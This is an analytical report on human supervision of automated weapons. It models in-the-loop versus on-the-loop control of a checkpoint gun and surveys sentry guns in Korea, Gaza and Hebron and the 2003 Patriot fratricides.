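The bias adds 22 wrongful shootings under either arrangement. This multiplies the number by five when the Marine is in the loop and raises it by less than half when the Marine is on the loop, so comparing proportions could make in-the-loop control look much more vulnerable to bias than it is. The biased Marine in the loop still causes fewer wrongful shootings than the unbiased Marine on the loop.

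In the extreme case where the Marine always agreed with the machine, the gun would fire on 56 of 100 harmless cars with the Marine in the loop and on all 100 with the Marine on the loop. The approval step would prevent the other 44 shootings only because the Marine missed the alert or approved too late, and human judgement would play no part.

The 50 percent figure is an assumption, and only experiments can show how much people defer to a machine when deciding whether to use force.

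### Changing the time to act

The assumed 70 percent chance of acting in time might be reasonable for a car at 50 km/h, which leaves the Marine 4.6 seconds. At 80 km/h, the Marine has 1.4 seconds, and the chance might fall to 20 percent. If obstacles slowed cars to 30 km/h, the Marine would have 10.4 seconds, and the chance might rise to 95 percent. The table varies only this assumed chance and leaves out automation bias.

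| Chance of acting in time | Harmless cars fired on, in the loop | Attackers engaged, in the loop | Harmless cars fired on, on the loop | Attackers engaged, on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (80 km/h) | 2 | 14% | 86 | 98% |
| 70% (50 km/h) | 6 | 50% | 50 | 94% |
| 95% (30 km/h) | 8 | 68% | 32 | 92% |

At 80 km/h, the gun rarely fires at anyone when a Marine is in the loop, and it fires at nearly every car it flags when a Marine is on the loop. Slower traffic helps most where each arrangement is weakest. With a Marine in the loop, the share of attackers engaged rises from 14 to 68 percent. With a Marine on the loop, wrongful shootings fall from 86 to 32. Slower traffic also does some minor harm, because the Marine in the loop approves a few more wrongful shots in time and the Marine on the loop mistakenly vetoes a few more shots at attackers.

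A lane of concertina wire that slows cars could therefore improve the outcome more than a change to the software would.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation multiplies the three steps as if they were independent, but a confusing car may make the Marine both slower and more likely to misjudge it. Suppose that half the flagged cars are easy, and the Marine always judges them correctly and in time. Of the difficult half, the Marine judges 80 percent correctly and acts in time on 40 percent. The averages are still 90 percent judged correctly and 70 percent acted on in time, but wrongful shootings fall by only 3 under each kind of supervision, from 6 to 3 in the loop and from 50 to 47 on the loop.

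It matters more if the same evidence misleads both the machine and the Marine. Douer and Meyer assume that the human and the machine observe unrelated properties of the target, for example because one uses visible light and the other electromagnetic signals. At a checkpoint, both might react to a car that fails to slow down. The machine would then tend to flag the harmless cars that also look threatening to a person, and the Marine might judge only half of them correctly. That would produce the same 28 and 72 wrongful shootings as automation bias, even if the Marine ignored the machine's output. Investigators couldn't tell from the outcomes alone which of the two problems a checkpoint had.

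Experience with the machine will also change how the Marine responds. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019), an operator can become "a rubber stamp" for a system that is usually right, especially under time pressure. False alarms can have the opposite effect. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, mention the "alarm fatigue" that results when intensive care monitors give many alarms that need no response. With about 100 false flags for each attacker, a Marine who learned how every case turned out might stop taking flags seriously, while one who rarely found out might go on trusting them.

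The model also gives the Marine only two choices, although checkpoints can have barriers, spike strips and empty areas to let a car pass into. These would help most when the Marine is unsure. Using a barrier on a car by mistake is dangerous, according to the base gate standard, but the driver may survive. If a barrier could hold cars long enough for guards to look inside, the Marine would no longer have to resolve every doubtful case by shooting.

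Attackers will also adapt to the machine. In one of the four attacks in the Department of Defense's gate standard, a driver whom the guards have turned away drives towards the exit at 10 mph as if obeying, then accelerates into the base. A machine that relied mainly on speed would flag him late or not at all, so its detection rate would fall below 99 percent. The 2019 weapons paper gives a similar example with aircraft, where an enemy is known to fake the radio signals that identify civilian planes. The operator has to decide quickly about a slow aircraft that signals it is civilian but seems to be on a hostile approach.

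The model also leaves out cars that the machine does not flag. A Marine might spot the 1 percent of attackers that the machine misses, or might shoot at a harmless car that the machine had correctly cleared.

### How much of the outcome the Marine determines

A Marine in the loop approves every shot, yet may have almost no effect on which cars the gun fires at. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, measures that effect. It deals with causal responsibility, the human's share in producing the outcome, which is separate from moral or legal blame. For a weapon that classifies a target and leaves the choice to a person, the formula is:

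Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the machine's classification of a car, and Z is whether the gun fires. H is Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. H(Z) is −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible outcome. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about whether the gun will fire that remains once the machine's classification is known. In the model, this remaining uncertainty comes from the human.

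The result runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the machine's classification completely determines whether the gun fires, and 1 if the classification has no bearing on it.

In a small example, 100 cars arrive and the machine flags 20. The gun can fire only with the Marine's approval, and the Marine never fires on an unflagged car.

| Flagged cars the Marine approves | H(Z) | H(Z given Y) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
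| All 20 | 0.72 | 0 | 0% |
| 19 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 8% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 43% |

In the last row, a flagged car has an even chance of being fired on, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty for the fifth of cars that are flagged and none for the rest. H(Z|Y) is therefore 0.2 bits. The gun fires on 10 percent of all cars, so H(Z) is 0.47 bits, and 0.2 divided by 0.47 is 43 percent.

In the top row, the Marine presses the button 20 times but contributes nothing by this measure, because the machine would have fired at the same 20 cars if its output had been connected directly to the trigger.

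A low score does not show that the Marine was careless. A Marine who examined all 20 cars through binoculars and agreed with the machine each time would score 0, the same as one who never looked up. A Marine who tossed a coin for each flagged car would score about 43 percent. Douer and Meyer rule out coin-tossing in their weapon example by assuming a rational human who knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of all the information.

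For such a human, the share depends mainly on how well the person and the machine each tell targets from harmless objects. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, the human's share falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If their sensitivities are equal, the human's share is about 40 to 60 percent when both are good and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor. These results come from an example in which one object in five is a target, a far higher proportion than at a checkpoint, but Douer and Meyer found that changing the proportion did not alter their conclusions.

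The human's share rises if the person and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. Even with a machine three times as sensitive as the human, a large enough disagreement raises the share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. A Marine who thinks killing a family is far worse than the machine's settings imply will overrule it more often.

Douer and Meyer also conclude that in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can give the human the same share. Their model ignores time. The person has to decide whether to engage in both arrangements, which differ only in whether that decision requires pressing something. The checkpoint example gives the same result if the Marine never misses an alert and always acts in time. Under both arrangements, the gun then fires on 10 flagged harmless cars and 90 percent of flagged attackers, and the Marine's share is 41 percent.

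Applying the formula to the 10,000 cars with the original lapses restored gives the Marine an influence score of 45 percent in the loop and 22 percent on the loop. Automation bias lowers these scores to 31 and 14 percent. The 45 percent is higher than the 41 percent for a Marine with no lapses because missed alerts and late approvals also count as human influence, so a system designer should not aim simply for the highest score.

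Douer and Meyer's 2019 laboratory test had a similar result. Sixty students decided whether rectangles standing for factory products were defective, and a machine advised them with a red or green light. When the rectangles were hard to tell apart and the light was accurate, the best strategy would have given the students a 12 percent share. Their actual share was 46 percent, and they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. The students had 30 seconds for each rectangle and nobody's life depended on the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how Marines would behave.

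ResQu gives an average over many cases, so an investigator could not calculate it for one shooting. In their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer propose two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. The other measures how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew and how serious each possible mistake would be.

In one example, a machine flags a real threat and a person rejects the warning. The chance of a threat is 72 percent based on the machine alone, 1 percent based on the person's own observation, and 8 percent based on both. The person supplied 79 percent of the information and made a fully reasonable choice, even though it turned out badly. A Marine who refused to shoot at a flagged car that then exploded could be in the same position.

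*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead scores an action by comparing it with an alternative. The two approaches could give very different results for the Marine who approved all 20 shots. ResQu gives that Marine a zero share of responsibility because the approvals followed the machine's flags exactly. But if each approval is compared with refusing, it was decisive, because the gun would not have fired without it.

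## Sentry guns in Korea, on the Gaza fence and in Hebron

A sentry gun is a turret that finds and follows targets with its own cameras and aims a weapon at them. Because it guards a fixed post that people approach, it is the closest existing machine to the one in the worked example. Few armies have bought one. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identified only three models, the SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II (South Korea) and the Sentry Tech (Israel). In 2022 the Israeli army installed a related machine, which fires less-lethal ammunition, above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank.

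No known public report shows any of these machines firing at a person without an operator's approval. At least one can fire without that approval, however, and the reasons a human still approves each shot differ from machine to machine.

### How the SGR-A1 challenges an intruder

Samsung Techwin, then the electronics group's defence subsidiary, built the SGR-A1 to replace soldiers guarding the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land that separates the two Koreas. When South Korea unveiled it in 2006, the Commerce Ministry said it could sound an alarm and fire a machine gun or rubber bullets, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. Published descriptions suggest roughly this sequence:

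1. Low-light cameras and heat and motion detectors pick up something moving.
2. Pattern-recognition software works out whether it is a person or something else, such as a vehicle.
3. The machine follows the target and alerts an operator in a command centre.
4. The machine or the operator challenges the intruder through a loudspeaker. Someone who belongs there can answer with an access code.
5. The software looks for signs of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands.
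6. If the intruder neither answers nor surrenders, the gun can open fire.

The ministry said the machine could tell people from vehicles at up to 1.2 miles in daylight. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives a daytime range of two miles for spotting a target, while the light machine gun reaches only about 800 metres. By those figures, a person walking across open ground would be in view for nearly half an hour before coming within range, which gives the operator far more time than a Marine watching a car at 150 metres.

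According to SIPRI, once the robot raises the alarm, an operator takes control, speaks to the intruder, watches the reaction and decides whether to fire. Each robot needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

The access code and the surrender check each give an intruder a way to avoid being shot. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of the machine being tested with a soldier playing a surrendering enemy, but no known public figures show how often it recognises the gesture. The surrender check would do little to protect drivers, who have both hands on the wheel and signal compliance by braking. A driver who has missed the warning signs would not know to surrender.

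The biggest difference between the DMZ and a checkpoint is who approaches. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, explains that the SGR-A1 does not need to tell friend from foe because South Korea presumes that anyone entering the DMZ is an enemy. The gun therefore only has to detect a person, which it can do from heat and movement. At a checkpoint, there are nearly always people present, almost all of them harmless.

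### Whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself

Everyone agrees that the SGR-A1 finds and follows targets automatically, but there is disagreement about whether its software can also fire the weapon. According to *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems*, a brochure from the manufacturer, Samsung, the machine can choose which target to follow or leave the choice to the operator. The brochure lists the weapon as an optional extra that an operator fires remotely while a response team is on its way.

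Lin and colleagues wrote, without citing a document or test, that either a soldier or the robot itself, in a fully automatic mode, can fire the gun. Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought that reliable reports also suggested this. He listed a leading roboticist, a Red Cross journal and several large news outlets, but their reports may not be independent of one another. He also relied on a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green took this to imply that the robot could make that decision, though an engineer might have said the same thing about a robot that was unable to fire alone.

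Samsung repeatedly denied that the robots could fire on their own. In 2007 the company told Popular Science that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". According to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, the company still maintained in 2013 that a human in a remote bunker must decide whether to fire, although experts suggested that an operator could hack the robot to let it make its own decisions.

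Descriptions of the robot in use mostly support Samsung's account. Army Technology reported that during a trial in 2010 the robots alerted a command centre, which could order them to open fire. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, called the robot "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" in a 2012 caption, which said it fires if a human grants the command.

At United Nations talks in 2015, South Korea's government said it was wary of weapons that remove meaningful human control, because they might malfunction, leave nobody accountable and raise ethical concerns. The statement was about such weapons in general and does not show what the SGR-A1 can do. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted it in a letter asking the foreign minister whether a new military AI centre planned to develop such weapons.

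Velez-Green argues that Samsung and the government could not admit to an automatic mode, if one existed, because of the bad press. His argument is a reason to give their denials less weight, but it is not evidence that the mode exists, and he accepts that outsiders cannot be sure.

The project is highly classified. Officials would not disclose how many robots took part in the 2010 trial or where they stood, and the firing software has never been public. Published accounts of the robot's deployment also conflict. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that South Korea had reportedly tested the robot in the DMZ and had several in operation. SIPRI wrote in 2017 that the army had already retired it and had never fielded it in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. SIPRI also wrote that the army had tested the robot in Afghanistan and Iraq. One account of the 2010 trial places the robots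 just outside the zone's southern boundary, which is consistent with SIPRI's version.

Whatever the truth about the SGR-A1, Velez-Green makes a serious case for letting such a gun fire under supervision. One operator may be watching several guns, and attackers who come in waves or at several points at once could overwhelm an operator who has to approve every shot. A sniper might escape before the operator approves the shot. A border that is harder to break through would also deter an invasion.

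He acknowledges that if the gun fired on the wrong people, an operator could shut it down with a signal or a switch on the machine, but probably too late to save the first of them. He accepts that risk in the DMZ because civilians cannot get in. He would not accept it on the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross illegally pose no military threat. By the same reasoning, a checkpoint would be among the worst places for such a gun, because checkpoints are meant to let civilians through.

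In May 2026 South Korea's defence ministry announced that it would cut the number of troops at guard posts near the DMZ from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI surveillance, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes a plan for a rebuilt post that soldiers would occupy only during operations. A tower with radar, cameras and laser sensors would keep watch, and the post would respond to enemy movement with remote-controlled machine guns and grenade launchers.

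"Remote-controlled" implies that a person fires the weapons. However, *Defense Innovation 4.0*, from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, plans to move the ministry's unmanned systems in stages from a remote control centre to "full automation", without specifying whether that includes the decision to fire. Having fewer soldiers watch more posts would also create the situation Velez-Green describes, in which approving each shot is hardest.

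### The Super aEgis II and its password

There is no dispute that the arms company DODAAM designed the other Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, to carry out every step by itself, from detecting a person to issuing a spoken warning and firing. The turret, completed in 2010, carries a 12.7 mm machine gun and can lock on to a person at 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. It turns at 60 degrees a second, so it can face a target directly behind it in three seconds.

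SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried that the gun might make mistakes and requested safeguards. DODAAM then gave the gun three modes. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to fire. In the human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop modes, the gun fires by itself.

DODAAM, the maker, claimed in the middle of the last decade that all its customers had chosen the first mode. The reported buyers were Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the guns to guard air bases and other important sites. Air bases have staff, delivery drivers and people who have taken a wrong turning, so a mistake is much easier to imagine there than in an empty border zone. Army Guide's product listing, *Super aEgis II Robot*, still advertises both manual and autonomous firing "with Safety".

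How much the password protects a driver depends on when the operator types it in. Entering it for each target forces the operator to pause and act deliberately. In the worked example, though, the Marine had 1.4 seconds to judge a car at 80 km/h and act, which is hardly enough time to type a password. A Marine who expected such cars would be tempted to unlock the gun at the start of the watch and leave it unlocked. The manual command would then be the only approval, and the password would only keep strangers from using the gun.

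The gun's long range gives a guard little extra time to judge whether a car is a threat. A car at 80 km/h takes more than two minutes to cover 3 km, but for most of that distance it looks like any other car. The evidence that worries a guard, a failure to slow down at the signs, appears only in the last few seconds.

Sensors that detect something other than movement could help. SIPRI relays a report that the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. If this works, it would give a guard direct evidence of a bomb carried by a pedestrian, but not of one in the boot of a car. DODAAM was also working on software to recognise friends and enemies by their uniforms, but this would not distinguish a bomber from civilians at a checkpoint, because both would be wearing ordinary clothes.

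### Approving a shot on the Gaza fence

Unlike the Korean guns, the Sentry Tech is known to have shot people. The Israeli army began installing it along the Gaza fence in 2007. Pillboxes stand a few hundred metres apart, each with a heavy machine gun under a protective dome. Fibre-optic cables connect them to a control room, where one soldier operates the gun using pictures and warnings from cameras, ground sensors, radar, aircraft and drones. The gun can find a target and stay aimed at it, but it fires only on the operator's command.

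Sensors alert the operator to someone near the fence. The operator takes control, looks through the gun's camera and can speak to the person through the system's audio equipment. The operator needs a commander's authorisation before shooting at anyone. Israeli sources call that process complex but say it can take less than two minutes. They say operators mostly fire warning shots, when they fire at all, because people often retreat as soon as the dome opens. The opening dome works much like the flare or warning light at an American checkpoint.

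Even so, operators have shot dozens of people with these guns. The first reported killing was in December 2008, during an Israeli offensive in Gaza.

Two minutes is reasonable for a person on foot, who walks about 170 metres in that time. A car at 80 km/h covers nearly 2.7 km, and the gun's range is only about 1.5 km. If a Marine had to follow the same procedure, the car could come into range, reach the post and explode before the commander decided. A checkpoint could keep the second approval only by making it much faster, or by having the commander decide in advance what kinds of behaviour would justify a shot. If the commander decided in advance, the Marine would apply that rule without a second opinion on the particular car.

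A second person is also a weaker check if both are looking at the same screen. A commander who has only the gun's camera feed and the operator's description of a suspicious figure may make the same mistake as the operator. A Marine standing at the post can at least look at the car directly, or ask another guard who has a different view.

On 7 October 2023, before its fighters crossed the fence, Hamas used drones to drop explosives on the remote-controlled guns and on the towers that carried the army's cameras and communications. Soldiers in the control rooms could no longer see the fence or fire at the people breaking through it.

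The attack showed that a gun with a distant operator in the loop is useless, even if undamaged, when the operator cannot see what is happening or send a command. Under on-the-loop control, an undamaged gun would have kept working, but nobody could have stopped it, so in practice the human would have been out of the loop. Designers can avoid that by making the gun shut down when it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop the gun from firing by jamming the link. SIPRI found that Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down missiles aimed at vehicles, apparently shuts down when it loses contact if it is on an unmanned vehicle.

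A Marine beside the gun could use a short cable, which is much harder to cut or jam than a long-distance link. The Marine could also take over with a rifle if the gun failed, as long as enough Marines remained to hold the post.

### The launcher above a Hebron checkpoint

Of these weapons, the one in Hebron is in surroundings most like those of a Marine checkpoint. According to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022), *Haaretz* reported in September 2022 that Israeli forces had placed a remote-controlled weapon at the checkpoint on Shuhada Street. The weapon, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, stood over a roadblock where soldiers and Palestinians had often clashed, in a crowded area that hundreds of people pass through.

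It is a less-lethal weapon, intended to hurt people or drive them away without killing them. The launcher can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot and did not plan to fire live rounds by remote control, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a repost of the Haaretz report. At the nearby Al-Arub refugee camp, where the army installed two more turrets, residents said the machines had repeatedly drenched the hillside in tear gas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022).

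Less-lethal ammunition can still do serious harm. Sponge-tipped bullets have badly injured people in Israel and the West Bank, and a spokeswoman for the Israeli rights group B'Tselem said they can even kill. But a mistake usually does less harm than one with a machine gun, which may make soldiers readier to fire. One Al-Arub resident described clashes almost every night in which the turret fired gas up and down the hill. The Hebron turret controls crowds and cannot do the job a Marine's gun has to do, because a sponge-tipped bullet would not stop a car bomb.

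Accounts of who fires it seem to conflict. In the Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times carried, Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said that a person selects the targets and ammunition, and that there is always "a man in the loop" deciding whether a target is legitimate. Euronews (2022) quoted Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old who lives in Al-Arub, as saying that a soldier "presses a button or something and it fires by itself".

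Both descriptions fit the way the system works. A soldier watches the camera picture and chooses whom to shoot. The software locks on to that person, or a particular part of the body, and follows it. It allows the shot only after it has assessed factors such as distance, wind and speed. Someone in the street would see a turret follow a person and fire with no soldier near it.

If the soldier gives the command before the software is ready, the shot comes after a delay. A boy who was about to throw a stone might drop it during that delay, and the soldier then has to notice and cancel, as the Marine in the earlier example has to when a driver brakes after the approval. The delay may be only a fraction of a second, but Smart Shooter has not publicly stated its length.

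The army said the technology reduces inaccurate fire, lets soldiers aim at less sensitive parts of the body and spares bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, agreed that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and feel no emotion. He also expected such systems to use deadly force eventually unless countries agreed on rules. Better aim protects people near a target but not someone the soldier should not have targeted.

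Residents' objections went beyond the weapon's accuracy. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, feared that somebody might misuse or hack it and that nobody would be held accountable. He also said that the army was using Palestinians to test products for Israeli companies. People in Al-Arub complained that the turrets fired without warning. If they are right, the system lacked the spoken challenge that even the SGR-A1 issues before firing.

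The launchers in Hebron may differ from lethal weapons only in their ammunition. Smart Shooter also sells the Smash Hopper, which Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station* describes as a 15-kilogram station that lets a soldier fire an assault rifle by remote control. It too has automated target detection. It is not publicly known whether the Hebron launchers could fire live rounds. Israel was already using remote-controlled guns with live ammunition in Gaza, so a rule against them in the West Bank was a policy choice.

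The Hebron system's current status is uncertain. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported in June of that year that Smart Shooter turrets had recently been installed in Hebron and Bethlehem. No known public statement since then confirms whether the army ended the pilot, made the system permanent or removed it.

### A lock, a setting or an order

A technical lock, a setting or an order can stop a gun from firing without approval. With a technical lock, the gun cannot fire until a person acts, unless someone alters the machine. With a setting, the gun can fire on its own, but its owner has chosen a mode in which it waits. With an order, the operator can fire at once but has instructions to get permission first.

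| Machine | What has to happen before it fires | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | By Samsung's account, an operator engages a key and presses a button | A lock if Samsung is right, a setting if Lin and colleagues are |
| Super aEgis II | An operator enters a password and gives a manual command | A setting |
| Sentry Tech | A commander authorises the shot and an operator fires | An order for the commander's part, apparently a lock for the operator's |
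| Hebron system | A soldier selects a person and the ammunition | By the maker's account, a lock |

The classification for the Hebron system covers only whether a person has to choose the target. The restriction to less-lethal ammunition appears to be an order.

In one mode, the Super aEgis II cannot fire until an operator enters a password, but its owner can switch it to another mode in which it needs no approval. A nervous commander could make that switch on the evening after a bombing. In the worked example, the change raised the number of harmless cars the gun fired on from 6 to 50 in every 100 it flagged.

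Even a lock may exist only in software. The experts who thought an operator could hack the SGR-A1 were suggesting that its owner could make the lock optional. A lock in the wiring, such as a switch that breaks the firing circuit unless somebody holds it down, would be harder to defeat and easier for an inspector to see.

An approval rule set by order is the easiest kind to adapt, because commanders can require two approvals on a quiet day and one during an attack without modifying the weapon. It is also the easiest to break under pressure, because a frightened operator who cannot reach the commander can still fire. On the Gaza fence, a shot fired without the commander's authorisation still requires the operator's command.

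Some militaries no longer require human approval to fire when the targets are machines. In May 2025 Ukraine unveiled Sky Sentinel, a turret with the same type of heavy machine gun as the Sentry Tech, and said it had shot down a Shahed attack drone without human input. A Shahed has nobody on board, so the gun did not have to judge anyone's intentions. Its success shows that a machine can find, track and hit a fast target by itself, but it is not evidence that a machine could distinguish a suicide bomber from a driver whose brakes have failed.

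Before loading a checkpoint gun, marines taking it over could test whether it had a true lock. They could disconnect the operator's controls, send a test vehicle towards the post and watch whether the gun tried to fire, then repeat the test in every mode on the menu. A gun with a true lock would hold fire each time. Based on SIPRI's description, the Super aEgis II should hold fire in the first mode and try to fire in the other two.

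## Patriot crews in 2003 and Lavender operators in Gaza

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can select targets and fire on its own while soldiers watch, much as a checkpoint gun would with a Marine on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A later Army study found that the crews had trusted the system too much. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers described a failure of in-the-loop supervision in Gaza. They said that officers had approved bombing targets proposed by a program called Lavender after reviewing each for about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes their account.

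### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers sit at radar screens. The computer classifies each object by its flight path and other characteristics. It also sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The military calls this identification friend or foe (IFF). Like an enemy aircraft, a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder will not answer.

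John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes Patriot's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator in the loop has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode, an operator on the loop can halt an engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, which is not possible with a bullet from a machine gun.

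Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly fighters or airliners. Patriot covers the crowded airspace below. The change was somewhat like moving a gun from the Korean border to a checkpoint. Hawley's early studies suggested that the software could not cope with ambiguous situations, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode.

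That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to handle each step. Crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army emerged from the war confident in it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance made automatic mode the default by 2002. The study, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army and Navy use similar weapons.

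### The Tornado on 23 March

At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, the second of two Royal Air Force Tornados returning from Iraq was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it on their screen under the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. It seemed to be heading straight for them, and it did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired, and the missile killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

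The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of them unrelated to the Patriot crew's judgement, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the engagement.

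The battery's equipment did not have the codes to send a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. A transponder without power might not have answered that either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was firing by itself.

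The crew fired promptly. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, and US Central Command's inquiry agreed, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But it attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, which the British counted as one of eight factors.

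It is unclear whether the crew was in the loop or on it. The British summary does not state the firing mode. Hawley implies that it was automatic, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, called the system's operating protocol "largely automatic". But CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. Hawley says the battery that shot down the other aircraft was in automatic mode, so the Tornado is more likely to have been a semi-automatic case.

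The mode may have made little difference. A crew that believed the symbol would have approved the shot in one mode and not stopped it in the other. This crew had noticed the alert and had a minute to respond, so the default probably did not decide the outcome. They had no second source of information, such as the view a Marine gets by looking up from the screen.

### The F/A-18 on 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but keep the system in automatic mode. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

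Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a night mission over central Iraq. Screens at two Patriot batteries and their command centre showed an incoming ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest account of what the crew of one battery, Echo, saw. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with Echo earlier in the war, but he relied on unnamed Army sources for that night. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position, and that the symbol indicated several batteries were tracking the missile.

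Each report seemed to confirm the others. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that the soldiers became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real and a direct threat. The soldiers were comparing similar radars running similar software, so agreement between the radars was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

With seconds left, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and White, who was 30, died. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot at that target. According to Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two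 missiles.

With the launchers on standby, the batteries would not fire unless a person acted, as with a human in the loop, but the action that released the missiles did not approve a particular engagement. A checkpoint gun could have the same flaw if it ran in automatic mode with the safety on. A Marine who released the safety to prepare for an approaching car might fire on it without meaning to. Separate controls for arming the gun and approving the shot would prevent this.

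Riggs's sources said the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles had launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 in White's flight change to a missile. That crew also had orders to launch, but it was further back and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command centre. The crew had authority to shoot but held fire because it no longer trusted the system.

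It is still unclear what the first missile track was. Central Command concluded that the soldiers had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together could produce these "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, checking the track's speed might not have exposed the mistake. None of the unit's data recorders was working, according to Riggs.

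### Human error and faulty equipment

The two shootings combined several kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The transponder failed, and the battery lacked one set of codes | Central Command's summary did not explain the misidentification |
| Classification | Broad criteria matched a descending aircraft | The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
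| Communication | The crew could not see the wider air picture | Several units repeated the same error to one another |
| Controls | No known fault | Readying a launcher also fired it |
| People | The crew fired promptly, as the Army had trained them to | An officer gave an order without intending its effect, by Hawley's account |

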